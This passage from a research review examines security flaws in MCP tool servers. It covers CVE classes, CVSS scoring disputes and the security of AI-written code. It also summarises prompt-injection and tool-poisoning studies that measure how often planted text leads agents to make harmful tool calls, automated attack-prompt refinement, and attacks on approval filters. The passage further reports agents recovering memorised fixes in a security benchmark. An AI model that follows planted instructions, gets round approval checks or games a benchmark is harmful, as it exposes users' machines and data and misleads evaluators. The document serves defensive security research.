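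Eight of the nine kinds of flaw are therefore old, but the shares of servers flagged look much closer, at 7.2% for the old kinds and 5.5% for the new one. The 5.5% rests on four alerts, however, and An and colleagues' results give little reason to trust unchecked alerts.

Mcp-scan also missed some risks that the researchers noticed while setting up the servers. One server for Apple Notes required access to the whole disk, and another, for a game-development program, approved sensitive operations automatically. Neither risk comes from a faulty line of code, and searching tool descriptions for bad patterns does not detect excessive permissions.

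### Published vulnerabilities by class

Vulnerability reports partly avoid this circularity, because a person can report anything that seems harmful without needing a rule for it. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected and sorted such reports in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. In February 2026 they searched the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs, for "MCP". Only 35 of the 116 results concerned open-source MCP servers, so counting every CVE that mentions MCP would overstate the number for servers about threefold. They added 18 valid reports from the issue pages of 100 popular server projects, for a total of 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

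| Class | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | 50.9% |
| Path traversal | 9 | 17.0% |
| Unauthorized access | 6 | 11.3% |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | 7.5% |
| SSRF | 3 | 5.7% |
| Code injection | 2 | 3.8% |
| SQL injection | 2 | 3.8% |

In 43 of the 53 cases (81%), outside input reaches a sensitive operation, which Shi and colleagues call a "taint-style" vulnerability. The other ten involve unauthorized access or DNS rebinding, which are also older than MCP. These cases are better evidence than the scans because the researchers sorted existing reports and none needed a new category.

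It also agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that few flaws in AI components need a model to take part. But both studies rely on the same kind of record, so both miss whatever such records leave out.

The collection process still somewhat favoured old classes of vulnerability. Shi and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities of servers, which excluded attacks that work through the host or the model. They also assumed that the tool's provider is honest, which excluded tool poisoning. And security researchers who hunt for CVEs tend to use the same scanners and look for the same patterns as the auditors, since a shell call in the code is easy to spot and demonstrate.

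The proportions of each class differ greatly from those in Hasan and colleagues' audit. Command injection makes up half of the published reports but isn't among SonarQube's eight patterns. Exposed credentials, the most common flaw in that audit, don't appear in the table above. Both sets of flaws are old, but a developer who relied on only one study would miss the most common flaw in the other.

Shi and colleagues' data on repairs weaken another part of the ordinary-bug view, the claim that the fixes are small. The average fix changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files and took 37.3 days. Four of the 41 repaired cases remained exploitable. The average can overstate the size of a typical fix, since a few large rewrites raise it and programmers often bundle a security fix with unrelated changes. Still, the data suggest that the one-line repairs in textbook examples are not typical of what maintainers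 do.

### What the records leave out

A flaw usually enters the public record when someone reports it and somebody accepts that it is a flaw. Equixly reported its results to the developers of the servers it had tested. It says 30% fixed the problem, 25% didn't answer, and 45% called the risk "theoretical" or "acceptable". Equixly counts the flaws in that last group as real, but they are less likely to get a CVE number.

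Maintainers can respond differently to the same behaviour. Markdownify and Microsoft's MarkItDown both have a tool that fetches a web page and converts it to Markdown, a simple text format. Markdownify would also fetch internal addresses, which became CVE-2025-5276. A contributor added a check that blocks private addresses, but Shi and colleagues report that it was easy to bypass. BlueRock described the same behaviour in MarkItDown, and OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* records that Microsoft rejected a report on it as working as intended. In a statement that Petri quotes, Microsoft said the scenario required a user to employ the feature "outside its intended design and normal usage patterns".

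Security Horror's *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a blog post on BlueRock's findings, calls this a plain case of SSRF, which web developers have been writing checks against since 2017. Microsoft assumes in its answer that the user chooses the address. If so, there is little to exploit, and many of the servers in BlueRock's 36.7% pose no danger. If a planted instruction can choose the address, a widely used server has an ordinary vulnerability that is missing from the public record. So the record leaves out some flaws of old kinds too, and a count of CVEs doesn't simply exaggerate their share.

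Attacks that use only valid calls are missing from the counts far more consistently. Invariant Labs' attack through GitHub's server, for example, involved no faulty product that could be assigned a CVE. The server's functions would have passed Equixly's tests for command injection, path traversal and SSRF, and Hasan and colleagues' scanner had no rule for what the agent did. Munio's rule for dangerous combinations is the only one in the table that directly describes the problem, but Munio scanned only servers that don't require a login, and GitHub's does.

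## How often planted text reaches a flaw, and how severity is scored

The audits count servers with flaws, but a flaw does harm only when an attacker can control the input that reaches it. The argument that agents make old bugs more dangerous is therefore partly a claim about how often that happens. Researchers can test it by measuring how often text planted by a stranger runs as a command on someone else's machine.

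### From planted text to a running command

An attack of this kind succeeds only if all of the following happen:

1. The agent reads the planted text.
2. The model follows it.
3. The harmful argument arrives intact, in a form that the flawed code will act on.
4. No approval request or filter stops the call.

Let r, f, a and u be the chances of these events, each given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the attack succeeds is then r × f × a × u.

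Suppose Ana's agent has already opened the stranger's description, so r is 1. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the model follows such text 10% of the time, the argument arrives intact 80% of the time, and half of the harmful calls get past approval. The chance of success per reading is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%. Over ten independent readings, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. A repair to the server lowers a, and for command injection, an allow-list that rejects shell characters brings it to zero, however often the model follows planted text.

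Real readings are seldom independent, because the same model tends to react to the same text in the same way. Suppose one model in ten always follows a certain text and the other nine never do. If each reading by the model that follows it succeeds 40% of the time, ten readings are almost certain to include a success. Averaged over all ten models, the chance per reading is still 4%, but the chance of at least one success in ten readings is only about 10%, because the attack never works on the other nine.

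Shi and colleagues found this kind of clustering when they tried 792 attack prompts on GPT-4o. Overall, 56.61% of tries succeeded, and 63.89% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The percentages fit three tries per prompt. If those tries had been independent, about 92% of the prompts would have succeeded at least once, so most prompts either worked nearly every time or hardly ever did.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may see a text fail and rewrite it. If an attacker plants text in a popular project and 1,000 agents read it, with a 4% chance of success on each, the attack will succeed 40 times on average, whether or not the readings are independent. But if all the agents run the same model, the attacker may well get no successes or several hundred.

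### Whether the agent reads the text

Most tests start with the hostile text already in front of the model, so there is little evidence on how often ordinary agents read such text. The existing evidence is mainly about whether agents have tools that would make an attack possible. Shi and colleagues sorted 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers by function and found that 14.8% provided web access, 7.1% database access, 6.1% file access and 5.0% terminal commands. Web tools are an obvious way for strangers' text to reach an agent, which could then use terminal tools to do harm. Because a host merges the tools from all its servers, an attack could use both even if they come from different servers.

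In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), researchers look for places where planted text could enter, without seeing any code. If a tool's description implies that outside content contributes to its response, they record a possible path from that content into the model's context, then check whether the other conditions for an attack are plausible. The result is a hypothesis for a tester to confirm, and it doesn't measure how often anyone plants text there.

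An attacker may need to plant only a little text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites PoisonedRAG, an attack on systems that look up documents before they answer. It succeeded 90% of the time with five malicious texts per target question in a knowledge base of millions of documents. Attacking a support desk is easier still, because the agent opens every ticket.

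For tool poisoning, r depends on what users install. Wang and colleagues put the poisoned description into the model's context in every test. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) likewise assumes someone has already connected the attacker's server, and its limitations section names installation reviews and lists of permitted tools among the things that could change the result. Rates from such tests apply only to users who have connected a malicious server.

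### Whether the model makes the call

The largest group of tests measures whether a model makes a call that its user didn't want, which doesn't require a bug in the server. Wang and colleagues counted a success when the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the poisoned instruction, and they looked only at the call the model wrote. The average success rate was 36.5% across 20 model configurations.

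Their breakdown by type of attack is also relevant to code flaws. Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time, while those that added an extra call to a related task succeeded 26.7% of the time. A branch name containing a command is also a changed argument, though more conspicuous than a different email address. Reasoning didn't protect the models. The small model Qwen3-8b followed 41.8% of the attacks with its reasoning mode on, against 14.0% with it off.

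In later tests, the results depended heavily on the model. *COPEX* (2026) tested nine models, with 15 runs each, by putting instructions into files that the agent would read. Three models never followed the instructions, three always did, and the other three did so in 33.3%, 53.3% and 93.3% of runs. The average, about 53%, is therefore of little use for judging a particular agent. Resistance to one attack also didn't carry over to another. Direct attacks, in which the hostile instruction was in the prompt itself, succeeded 60% of the time against one of the models that never followed instructions in files.

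Some researchers report higher rates for attacks they developed specially. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* gives a rate of 84.2% for MCP-ITP, a framework for tool poisoning. It also cites Maloyan and Namiot, who ran 847 scenarios on five servers and found MCP set-ups 23% to 41% more susceptible than comparable ones without MCP. That range compares two designs, so it can't be used as f in the formula.

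The rates also have different denominators. Wang and colleagues leave out invalid outputs. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) reports success only over the runs that its checking program completed, out of 2,592 planned on four OpenAI models. Attacks can also fail for reasons other than the model's resistance. *Log-To-Leak* reports that GPT-5 had trouble calling the tools of two servers and so never reached the planted instruction. A small software update could remove that protection.

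The lowest rates come from the newest models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the Trajectory Labs test in which no attack succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. The testers wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. The hostile text reached the agent through browser tools offered over MCP, and a successful attack would have caused harm such as data theft or financial fraud. With auto mode's protections off, the average success rate against the same models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions.

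Anthropic commissioned the test and sells one of the products in it, and it notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer. The testers tuned their attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the models in the comparison faced text that an attacker had refined against it, the kind of attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues warn about. The figures are good evidence that f has fallen sharply for attacks prepared on other models, but weaker evidence about attackers who can practise on the target.

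### Tests on servers with real flaws

Far fewer tests include a server with a bug in its code. The three that report numbers all give the harmful request to the agent directly, as if the user had typed it.

The 792 prompts that Shi and colleagues wrote belong to this group. Each one targets a published vulnerability, and they disguised many of the prompts with known techniques for getting round a model's safety training. They measured whether the prompts could lead GPT-4o to make the call that exploits the flaw. Their 56.61% result is relevant to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, where the user may well be the attacker. It covers only part of the route for an attack on Ana's laptop, because Ana has no reason to attack herself.

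The same experiment shows that a developer can lower f with little effort. A general warning in the tools' descriptions cut the success rate to 21.63%, and even a warning about the wrong type of flaw cut it to 9.89%. Having the model reconsider each call before making it cut the rate to 2.19% without any warning and to 0.04% with a warning about the right type of flaw. Only 7% of the tool descriptions the researchers had collected contained any security guidance. These success rates come from a single, older model, and a warning makes the harmful call less likely but doesn't repair the code.

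*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to simulating an attacker who adapts. The system first traces data through a server's code to find paths from a tool's arguments to a dangerous operation. For each path, a model writes four prompts in different styles. Each prompt goes to an agent connected to the server, and small programs attached to the dangerous operations record what reaches them. If the agent picked the wrong tool, the system rewrites the story around the request. If it picked the right tool but the harmful value didn't get through, the system changes the value. These two corrections match f and a in the formula.

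Sun and colleagues ran this on 39,884 repositories, with GPT-5.4 as the model, and found 106 previously unreported flaws. In every case the agent made the call, the value reached the vulnerable function, and the researchers could observe an effect. Sixty-seven of the flaws have CVE numbers so far. One is in bytebot, an agent for operating a computer that has about 11,000 stars on GitHub. Its file-writing tool pastes the destination path into a shell command that runs with administrator rights, so a path containing a command gives the attacker full control of bytebot's container. In lanhu-mcp, the harmful value was part of a web address, which the tool used as a project number in a file path without checking that it was a number.

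The 106 flaws come to less than 0.3% of the repositories, well below the 3.1% to 8.6% that Oliveira and Fiser estimated for exploitable flaws. But Sun and colleagues looked for only three kinds of flaw, counted only new ones, and left out tools that are supposed to run commands. Of 130 servers already known to be vulnerable, their system missed ten (7.7%). That figure somewhat understates the miss rate, because the system itself had found 67 of the 130. If all ten misses were among the other 63, it missed about 16% of those.

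This shows that a fairly recent model can be steered into many real flaws by someone who keeps trying. It doesn't give a success rate per attempt, since the prompts evolved until they worked. An outside attacker could run much of the same process independently, because the servers are open source and anyone can pay to use the model, but couldn't reproduce the victim's other tools or the victim's request that day.

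Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested complete hosts in *MCPSecBench*. The February 2026 version covers Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the editor Cursor, with 15 tries per attack. They connected each host to a server with a known command injection flaw and asked the host to run commands through that flaw. Claude Desktop refused all 15 times, while the other two complied every time.

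The results for a path traversal flaw were harder to interpret. Claude Desktop read the forbidden file 5 times, Cursor 4 times and GPT-4.1 never, but Claude Desktop refused only once and the others never refused. Most of the remaining attempts failed because the file wasn't at the path given in the request. Some requests hardly looked like attacks, such as one for the contents of `../README.md`, which a user might innocently want.

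Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they hid instructions in a log file and asked the hosts to process it, this time with no server flaw involved. None of the attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded, but the model never refused, and the researchers attributed the failures to wrong file paths. In the formula's terms, f was high and a was close to zero. The 0% success rate therefore doesn't show that the model resists planted text, since an attacker could get through by correcting a path. The sample was also small, and 15 failures in 15 tries are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 20%.

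Researchers have demonstrated the whole route, from a stranger's text through a model to a bug in a server's code, but there are no comparable rates for it. Snyk's researchers used a poisoned repository file and aws-mcp-server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian used a concert review on a site they had built to be vulnerable. Multiplying the published rates would not show how often the whole route succeeds, because they come from different models, hosts and texts, and the formula needs all its factors for the same attack.

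### Attacks that skip the model

If an attacker can connect to the server, f and u drop out of the calculation. The attacker sends the harmful argument directly, so the attack is as reliable as the flaw itself. The flaw in the Figma server could be exploited both directly and through planted text. Imperva found the direct routes, and Endor Labs describes an indirect one, in which an attacker hides instructions in a design file or comment for a coding assistant to read. In Yang and colleagues' tests, DNS rebinding succeeded in all 15 tries on all three hosts. Claude Desktop's refusals made no difference, because the attacker's web page sent its requests straight to the server, bypassing the model.

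*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a Git server, kjozsa_git-mcp, that runs whatever Git arguments it receives without checking who sent them. The developer passed the arguments as a list instead of using a shell, which is the fix recommended for `show_changes`. That doesn't help here because the caller controls the entire Git command. An attacker can change Git's text editor setting to a program of their choice.

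Better models therefore reduce the risk only for servers that outsiders can't reach.

### What people do with approval prompts

The last factor, u, depends partly on the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention. According to a later Anthropic post, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when they read something closely.

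The experiment in which 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command is better evidence. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Successive attempts are therefore not independent for this step either, and this decline favours the attacker. The 89% rate of Anthropic's automatic check didn't change with session length.

In the invented example, half of the harmful calls got past approval. Using the testers' refusal rate instead raises the chance per reading from 4% to about 7%, and the chance over ten independent readings to about 51%. With the automatic check, those chances are about 1% and 8%. The testers were working on practice code and knew they were being evaluated, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But the commands were plainly dangerous, and a command hidden in a branch name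 is easier to miss.

Many users have also switched off some of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as any Python command, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. For these users, u is close to 1 unless another filter applies. These figures cover one company's coding agent and its own shell commands, and users may treat MCP tool calls differently.

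Automatic filters can be attacked too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened its filter in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The filter also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret. Apollo built the attacks to find weak spots, so 7% is not the rate a user should expect in normal work.

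### How CVSS scores the same line

The publisher of a CVE usually adds a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score reflects how much damage an attack does and how easy it is in principle, but not how often attacks will succeed.

In version 3.1, when the damage stays within the reach of the flawed program, the base score is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place. Impact is 5.873 for a flaw that gives the attacker complete control over data and operation, as command injection typically does. Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four weights:

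- 0.85 if the attack comes over a network, 0.55 if it is local
- 0.77 if the attack is simple, 0.44 if it depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't control
- 0.85 if the attacker needs no account or other privileges, and less if they do
- 0.85 if no user has to do anything, 0.62 if a user must act

The first version of `show_changes` can get three different scores, depending on how the scorer understands the agent.

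| How the scorer sees the attack | Vector | User action | Exploitability | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana opens hostile content in a program on her laptop | Local | Required | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 |
| Hostile text arrives over the internet and Ana starts the review | Network | Required | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| An unattended agent fetches the text and acts on it | Network | None | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 |

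Each reading has a precedent. Scorers usually treat a malicious document that attacks a word processor as a local attack, and a malicious web page that attacks a browser as a network attack. An agent that reads a stranger's proposal resembles both. The highest score suits an agent that works through tickets overnight with nobody watching, and also a server that anyone on the internet can call, whether or not an agent is involved. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, so a company that sorts its repairs by category would treat the first two rows alike.

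CVSS has no field for whether a model will comply. A scorer could argue that compliance is outside the attacker's control and rate attack complexity as High, which lowers 7.8 to 7.0, 8.8 to 7.5 and 9.8 to 8.1. Another could counter that attackers can rehearse on their own copy and try again, and that some hosts comply every time, as Cursor did with the command injection server. Both positions are reasonable, and between them the same line of code can score anywhere from 7.0 to 9.8.

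The records vary too. The official record for the `git_diff` flaw in Anthropic's Git server follows the middle view. CodeAnt AI's *Command Injection in MCP Tool Server* gives CVE-2026-7812, a similar flaw in a server for editing code, a score of 7.3, with a summary that describes a server exposed over a network. The formula gives 7.3 both to a remote attack that needs no help and does limited damage, and to a local attack by someone with an account who needs a user's help and does complete damage. A reader can't tell from the number which one the scorer meant.

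OffSeq's *CVE-2026-7629* lists command injection in another server's code review tool. According to the entry, remote attackers can run any command, and there is a public exploit but no public fix, yet the flaw scores only 5.3, or medium. The score uses CVSS version 4.0, which has a different formula, so it can't be compared directly with the 7.3. A team that ranks its work by score alone would still put this server well down the list.

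Disagreement over scores is common outside MCP. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack* (2026) compares the scores of Patchstack, a company that issues CVEs, with those of NIST, the American standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database. For CVE-2022-40218, the two agree on how an attacker gets in. But Patchstack recorded no loss of confidentiality, while NIST recorded a high one because the public information listed no limiting factors. Scorers have to make assumptions when a record omits a fact, and for tool servers the missing fact is often whether the agent reads text from strangers.

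### When the caller could already run commands

Some disputes are about whether there is a vulnerability. Sun and colleagues did not count tools that exist to run commands, because a caller who runs a command through one has gained nothing. The kjozsa_git-mcp case is similar when the caller is another program on the same machine with the same user's rights, since that program could start the text editor itself. The same behavior becomes a vulnerability when the request comes from another computer, or from the model acting on a stranger's text.

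Zero Day Initiative's *win-cli-mcp-server resolveCommandPath Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reports that a remote attacker can run code, without logging in, on a server that gives agents a Windows command line. The advisory is right to call this a vulnerability if the operator had allowed only some commands, because the flaw lets a caller escape that restriction. If the operator had allowed every command, a sceptic could fairly reply that running commands is what the server is for. The project's developers issued an update, which suggests they saw something to repair.

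The largest dispute of this kind is over how Anthropic's SDKs start local servers. Patch Day Alert, in *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, argues on technical grounds that this is a vulnerability. The SDK runs the command it is given before it checks whether the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, as affected but without a CVE number.

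According to a press report reposted on longform.social, the makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two frameworks that support MCP, share Anthropic's view that the SDK isn't the place to keep out malicious input.

Both sides can be right about different products. If only a laptop's owner can edit the settings, the owner could have typed the same command into a terminal, so there is no vulnerability to score. If a web application lets visitors edit them without a login, the attack comes over the network and needs no user action, which the table scores at 9.8. That CVE belongs to the web application and is valid even if Anthropic is right that its SDK works as designed. Microsoft's rejection of the MarkItDown report also depends on who can choose the argument. CVE records for tool servers would prevent many of these disputes if they stated who the scorer expects to choose the argument.

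## Whether hurried or AI-generated code explains the rates

The audits measured how many tool servers have flaws, but not what caused them. The flaws may be common because beginners and people in a hurry write many of the servers, or because AI coding assistants write much of the code. Developers may also copy mistakes from reference servers and templates. Or tool servers may have these flaws because they run commands and open files, which gives their developers more chances to make such mistakes than most programs do.

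Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If haste is the cause, marketplaces could require code reviews. If AI-generated code is the cause, AI companies would have to change what their assistants write. If developers are copying flawed examples, the publishers can correct the originals but not the copies. If the flaws come from the work these servers do, developers need libraries that make the safe way to start a program or open a file the easiest one. Causes can also combine in one server, as when a beginner asks an assistant to adapt a flawed template.

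### What the job contributes

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of tool servers and 10% of ordinary software packages pass outside input to a shell, and that developers in both groups do so unsafely one time in five. Then 8% of the tool servers and 2% of the packages have a command injection flaw. The rate for tool servers is four times as high, although both groups of developers are equally careful.

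Endor Labs found that 34% of MCP implementations use functions related to command injection, which suggests that tool servers have many chances for this kind of flaw. Showing that they have more than ordinary packages would require the same count for those packages.

*BAXBENCH* (2025) provides better evidence. It is a set of 392 tasks in which language models write web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The tasks cover 28 small applications, each to be written in 14 frameworks across six programming languages. The model gets a formal description of the requests the program must answer. The researchers then run the finished program, check whether it works, and attack it.

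One of the applications is a calculator that should return 5 when a user sends `3 + 4 - 2`. The researchers also send it a `print` command, to see whether it runs untrusted code, and `10**10**10`, a number so large that calculating it would tie up the server. A program that passes the text to its language's built-in evaluator fails both tests. LangChain's maths component had much the same flaw, and a tool server with a calculator could easily have it too.

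The best of 11 models from early 2025 wrote a program that was both correct and secure in 35% of the tasks. Rates for particular weaknesses varied widely by application, from 0% to 84% for path traversal and from 0% to 37% for command injection. The zeros are unsurprising, because a program that opens no files can't have a path traversal flaw. The same models wrote all of these programs, so differences in who wrote them can't explain the ranges. An audit of servers that mostly handle files and commands should therefore find more of these flaws than an audit of weather servers, whoever wrote them.

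### Tests of AI-generated code

Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in 2021, and researchers have since run similar tests on many newer models. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), Veracode, which sells application-security software, gave more than 100 models 80 tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution. The models chose the insecure one 45% of the time, a figure that is widely quoted.

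Veracode selected tasks that gave a model a chance to introduce a flaw, which most lines of an ordinary program don't, so the 45% figure isn't the share of AI-written programs that are flawed. A tool server with ten risky operations would also be much more likely to contain at least one flaw than a server with one, even if the same model wrote both.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on work closer to what professional programmers do. "Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and accepting the model's code with little review. The researchers searched open-source Python projects for fixes to known vulnerabilities. They took the version before each fix and removed the whole affected feature. One agent wrote a request describing what the feature should do, without mentioning the security problem, and another agent built it. The researchers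 used the project's own tests to check whether the feature worked, and the tests that came with the fix to check whether it was secure.

The benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 such tasks. The agent framework SWE-agent, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working features most often, in 57% of tasks, but the feature was both working and secure in only 11.8%. So about four in five of its working solutions contained the vulnerability. In the paper's opening example, the agent's solution fails because it lacks a call to `check_unsafe_opts`. Judging by the name, that function checks for dangerous options, as Anthropic's Git server failed to do.

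Telling the agent what to watch for made little difference. Every agent already had a general reminder about security. When the researchers also named the exact type of weakness in each task, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share of working ones fell from 57% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, it listed about seven per task and still often missed the right one. Adding "make it secure" to a request therefore probably won't help a tool server's author much.

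These numbers don't show that people would have done better. SusVibes includes only tasks where the human programmer's first attempt worked but was vulnerable, so those attempts would score 100% for function and 0% for security. That selection makes the scores an unfair measure of human ability, and it also means the 11.8% isn't evidence that agents write worse code than people. The projects are also larger than a typical tool server. They average 236,000 lines of code, and an agent adding a feature to one may overlook a safeguard elsewhere in the project that a small new program wouldn't have.

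Experiments that gave only some programmers an AI assistant come closer to a comparison. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) describes two with conflicting results. In one, by Perry and colleagues, participants who used Codex, at the time an OpenAI model for writing code, introduced more vulnerabilities than the control group and were more confident in their work. In the other, by Sandoval and colleagues, participants with AI help did better on security. Both experiments used early assistants, so they are weak evidence of what a programmer with a 2026 agent would produce.

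### Files that credit an assistant

In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub for files that credit one of four AI assistants in phrases such as "by ChatGPT". They kept the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files in which the phrase was in a comment, and ran the code scanner CodeQL on them. It flagged at least one numbered weakness in 861 of 7,117 files, or 12.1%. More than nine in ten of the files credited ChatGPT.

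The sample makes it hard to tell whether a high rate of weaknesses comes from the AI tool or the person using it. Schreiber and Tippe note that people who credit an AI tool in a comment may be less experienced, or may be writing code for a course. The researchers also counted everything below the comment as AI-generated. The median distance from the comment to the first flagged weakness was 43 lines, so a person may have written some of the flawed code. They had no comparison group of files without such comments.

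Hasan and colleagues found a flaw in 7.2% of tool servers, but this doesn't show that tool servers are safer than AI-written code in general, because the 12.1% is a rate per file, not per server. If a program had ten files and each had an independent 12.1% chance of a flaw, the program would have a 72% chance of containing at least one. The two studies also used different scanners, CodeQL and SonarQube, with different rules. CodeQL's results include weaknesses such as failing to close a file after use, which an audit aimed at command injection would ignore.

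The programming language also matters. CodeQL flagged 16.18% of the Python files credited to ChatGPT and 2.50% of the TypeScript files. An audit with many Python servers could therefore report a much higher rate than one with many TypeScript servers, even if the same assistant wrote all of them. Researchers can easily lose such details when they cite a figure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the 12.1% to Python, although that figure covers all three languages.

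The same problems affect any comparison between tool servers and ordinary packages. A researcher who wants to know whether tool servers are worse than other software needs to run the same scanner with the same rules on both, count flaws in the same unit, and compare programs that are written in the same language and do similar work.

### Whether newer models write safer code

For most of the time these tests have existed, newer models wrote more working code but not much safer code. Zhao and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. With SWE-agent, the share of tasks with a working solution doubled from 18.3% to 37.1%. On the tasks that all four models in the study had solved, an average of 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's working solutions were secure across three agent frameworks, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

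Endor Labs has tested newer agents on an extended version of SusVibes, which the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* describes as 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. The scores below are from Compagna (2026), *Recall, not reasoning*, and include a correction made in June. The last column is the second score divided by the first.

| Agent | Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
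|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |

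From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, agents using Anthropic's models went from solving under half of the tasks to more than three quarters, but the secure share hardly changed. That share rose with Opus 4.7 and was higher still with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cursor produced the same amount of working code with GPT-5.5 as with Opus 4.6, but the GPT-5.5 code was secure about twice as often. The best models of 2026 therefore write safer code on this test, although most of their working solutions still fail the security tests.

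Small differences in the table mean little, because scores vary by two or three points between runs, according to Endor Labs' *GPT-5.5 sets a new code security record with Cursor, not Codex*. Compagna also didn't re-score the Sonnet 4 row. By August, Cursor with Claude Fable 5 had reached a higher score, 29.0%, according to *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a blog post from the software company Uvik. The median across the 24 combinations on the leaderboard was 14.8%.

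Compagna's correction removed cheating in which an agent recovered an existing fix instead of working one out. The reviewers confirmed 182 such cases, and in 137 of them the model seemed to have memorized the fix in training. It reproduced long comments word for word, along with the CVE numbers of flaws that the task hadn't named. Memorized fixes are useful in everyday work, but a model that can reproduce how one project repaired one function won't necessarily write a new tool server securely. The uncorrected scores would therefore have overstated how safely it writes new code.

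Veracode reports less progress. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 again comes first, with a secure solution in 68% of the tasks, but six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%. The average over all the models Veracode has tested is 56%, up from 55% in an earlier round. According to Veracode's post introducing the report, a model's size and whether it specialises in code make almost no difference.

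An earlier article by a Veracode executive, Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models scored 70% or more, while the version without reasoning scored 52%. If those figures are comparable with the 2026 ones, the top score hasn't risen since, but it was already well above the average. The average also includes Java, in which models produced secure code less than 30% of the time, so a tool server in Python or JavaScript should do better than the average.

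Veracode and Endor Labs sell security products, so both have a commercial interest in reporting that code is insecure. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) comes from outside the security industry. The researchers had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and an administrator's area. Each agent built it six times from prompts that listed the features and left security to the agent. The researchers then attacked the finished applications with 33 scripted exploits.

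Amplifying's summary of its research, *AI Security Decisions*, reports that Claude Code passed 84.7% of the 25 more important tests and Codex passed 83.3%. Both rates are far higher than Veracode's 56%, but each finished application still failed about four of the 25 tests on average, and a web application has to pass all of them to be safe. The two agents scored almost the same, whereas SusVibes found a clearer difference between GPT and Claude models. Six applications per agent are too few to settle which result is right.

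### Copied code and inherited defaults

Ong and Vikati think their scores mostly reflect the programming frameworks used in the two code repositories where the agents worked. A framework sets many security defaults before anyone writes a line of code, such as how to store passwords or whether to escape text on a page, and an agent that doesn't change those defaults inherits them. That would help to explain why two different models scored so alike. It would also apply to tool servers, because an author who starts from a template or a software kit inherits both its good and bad defaults.

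Copied code can raise the share of servers that an audit finds flawed, even if programmers make no more mistakes. Suppose 900 authors each write their own server, 45 of which (5%) are flawed, and 100 others copy one flawed template. An audit of all 1,000 servers would find 145 flawed, or 14.5%. Counting the copies as one server would give 46 flawed out of 901, or 5.1%. The higher rate better reflects how many users are exposed, while the lower rate better reflects how often programmers make the mistake.

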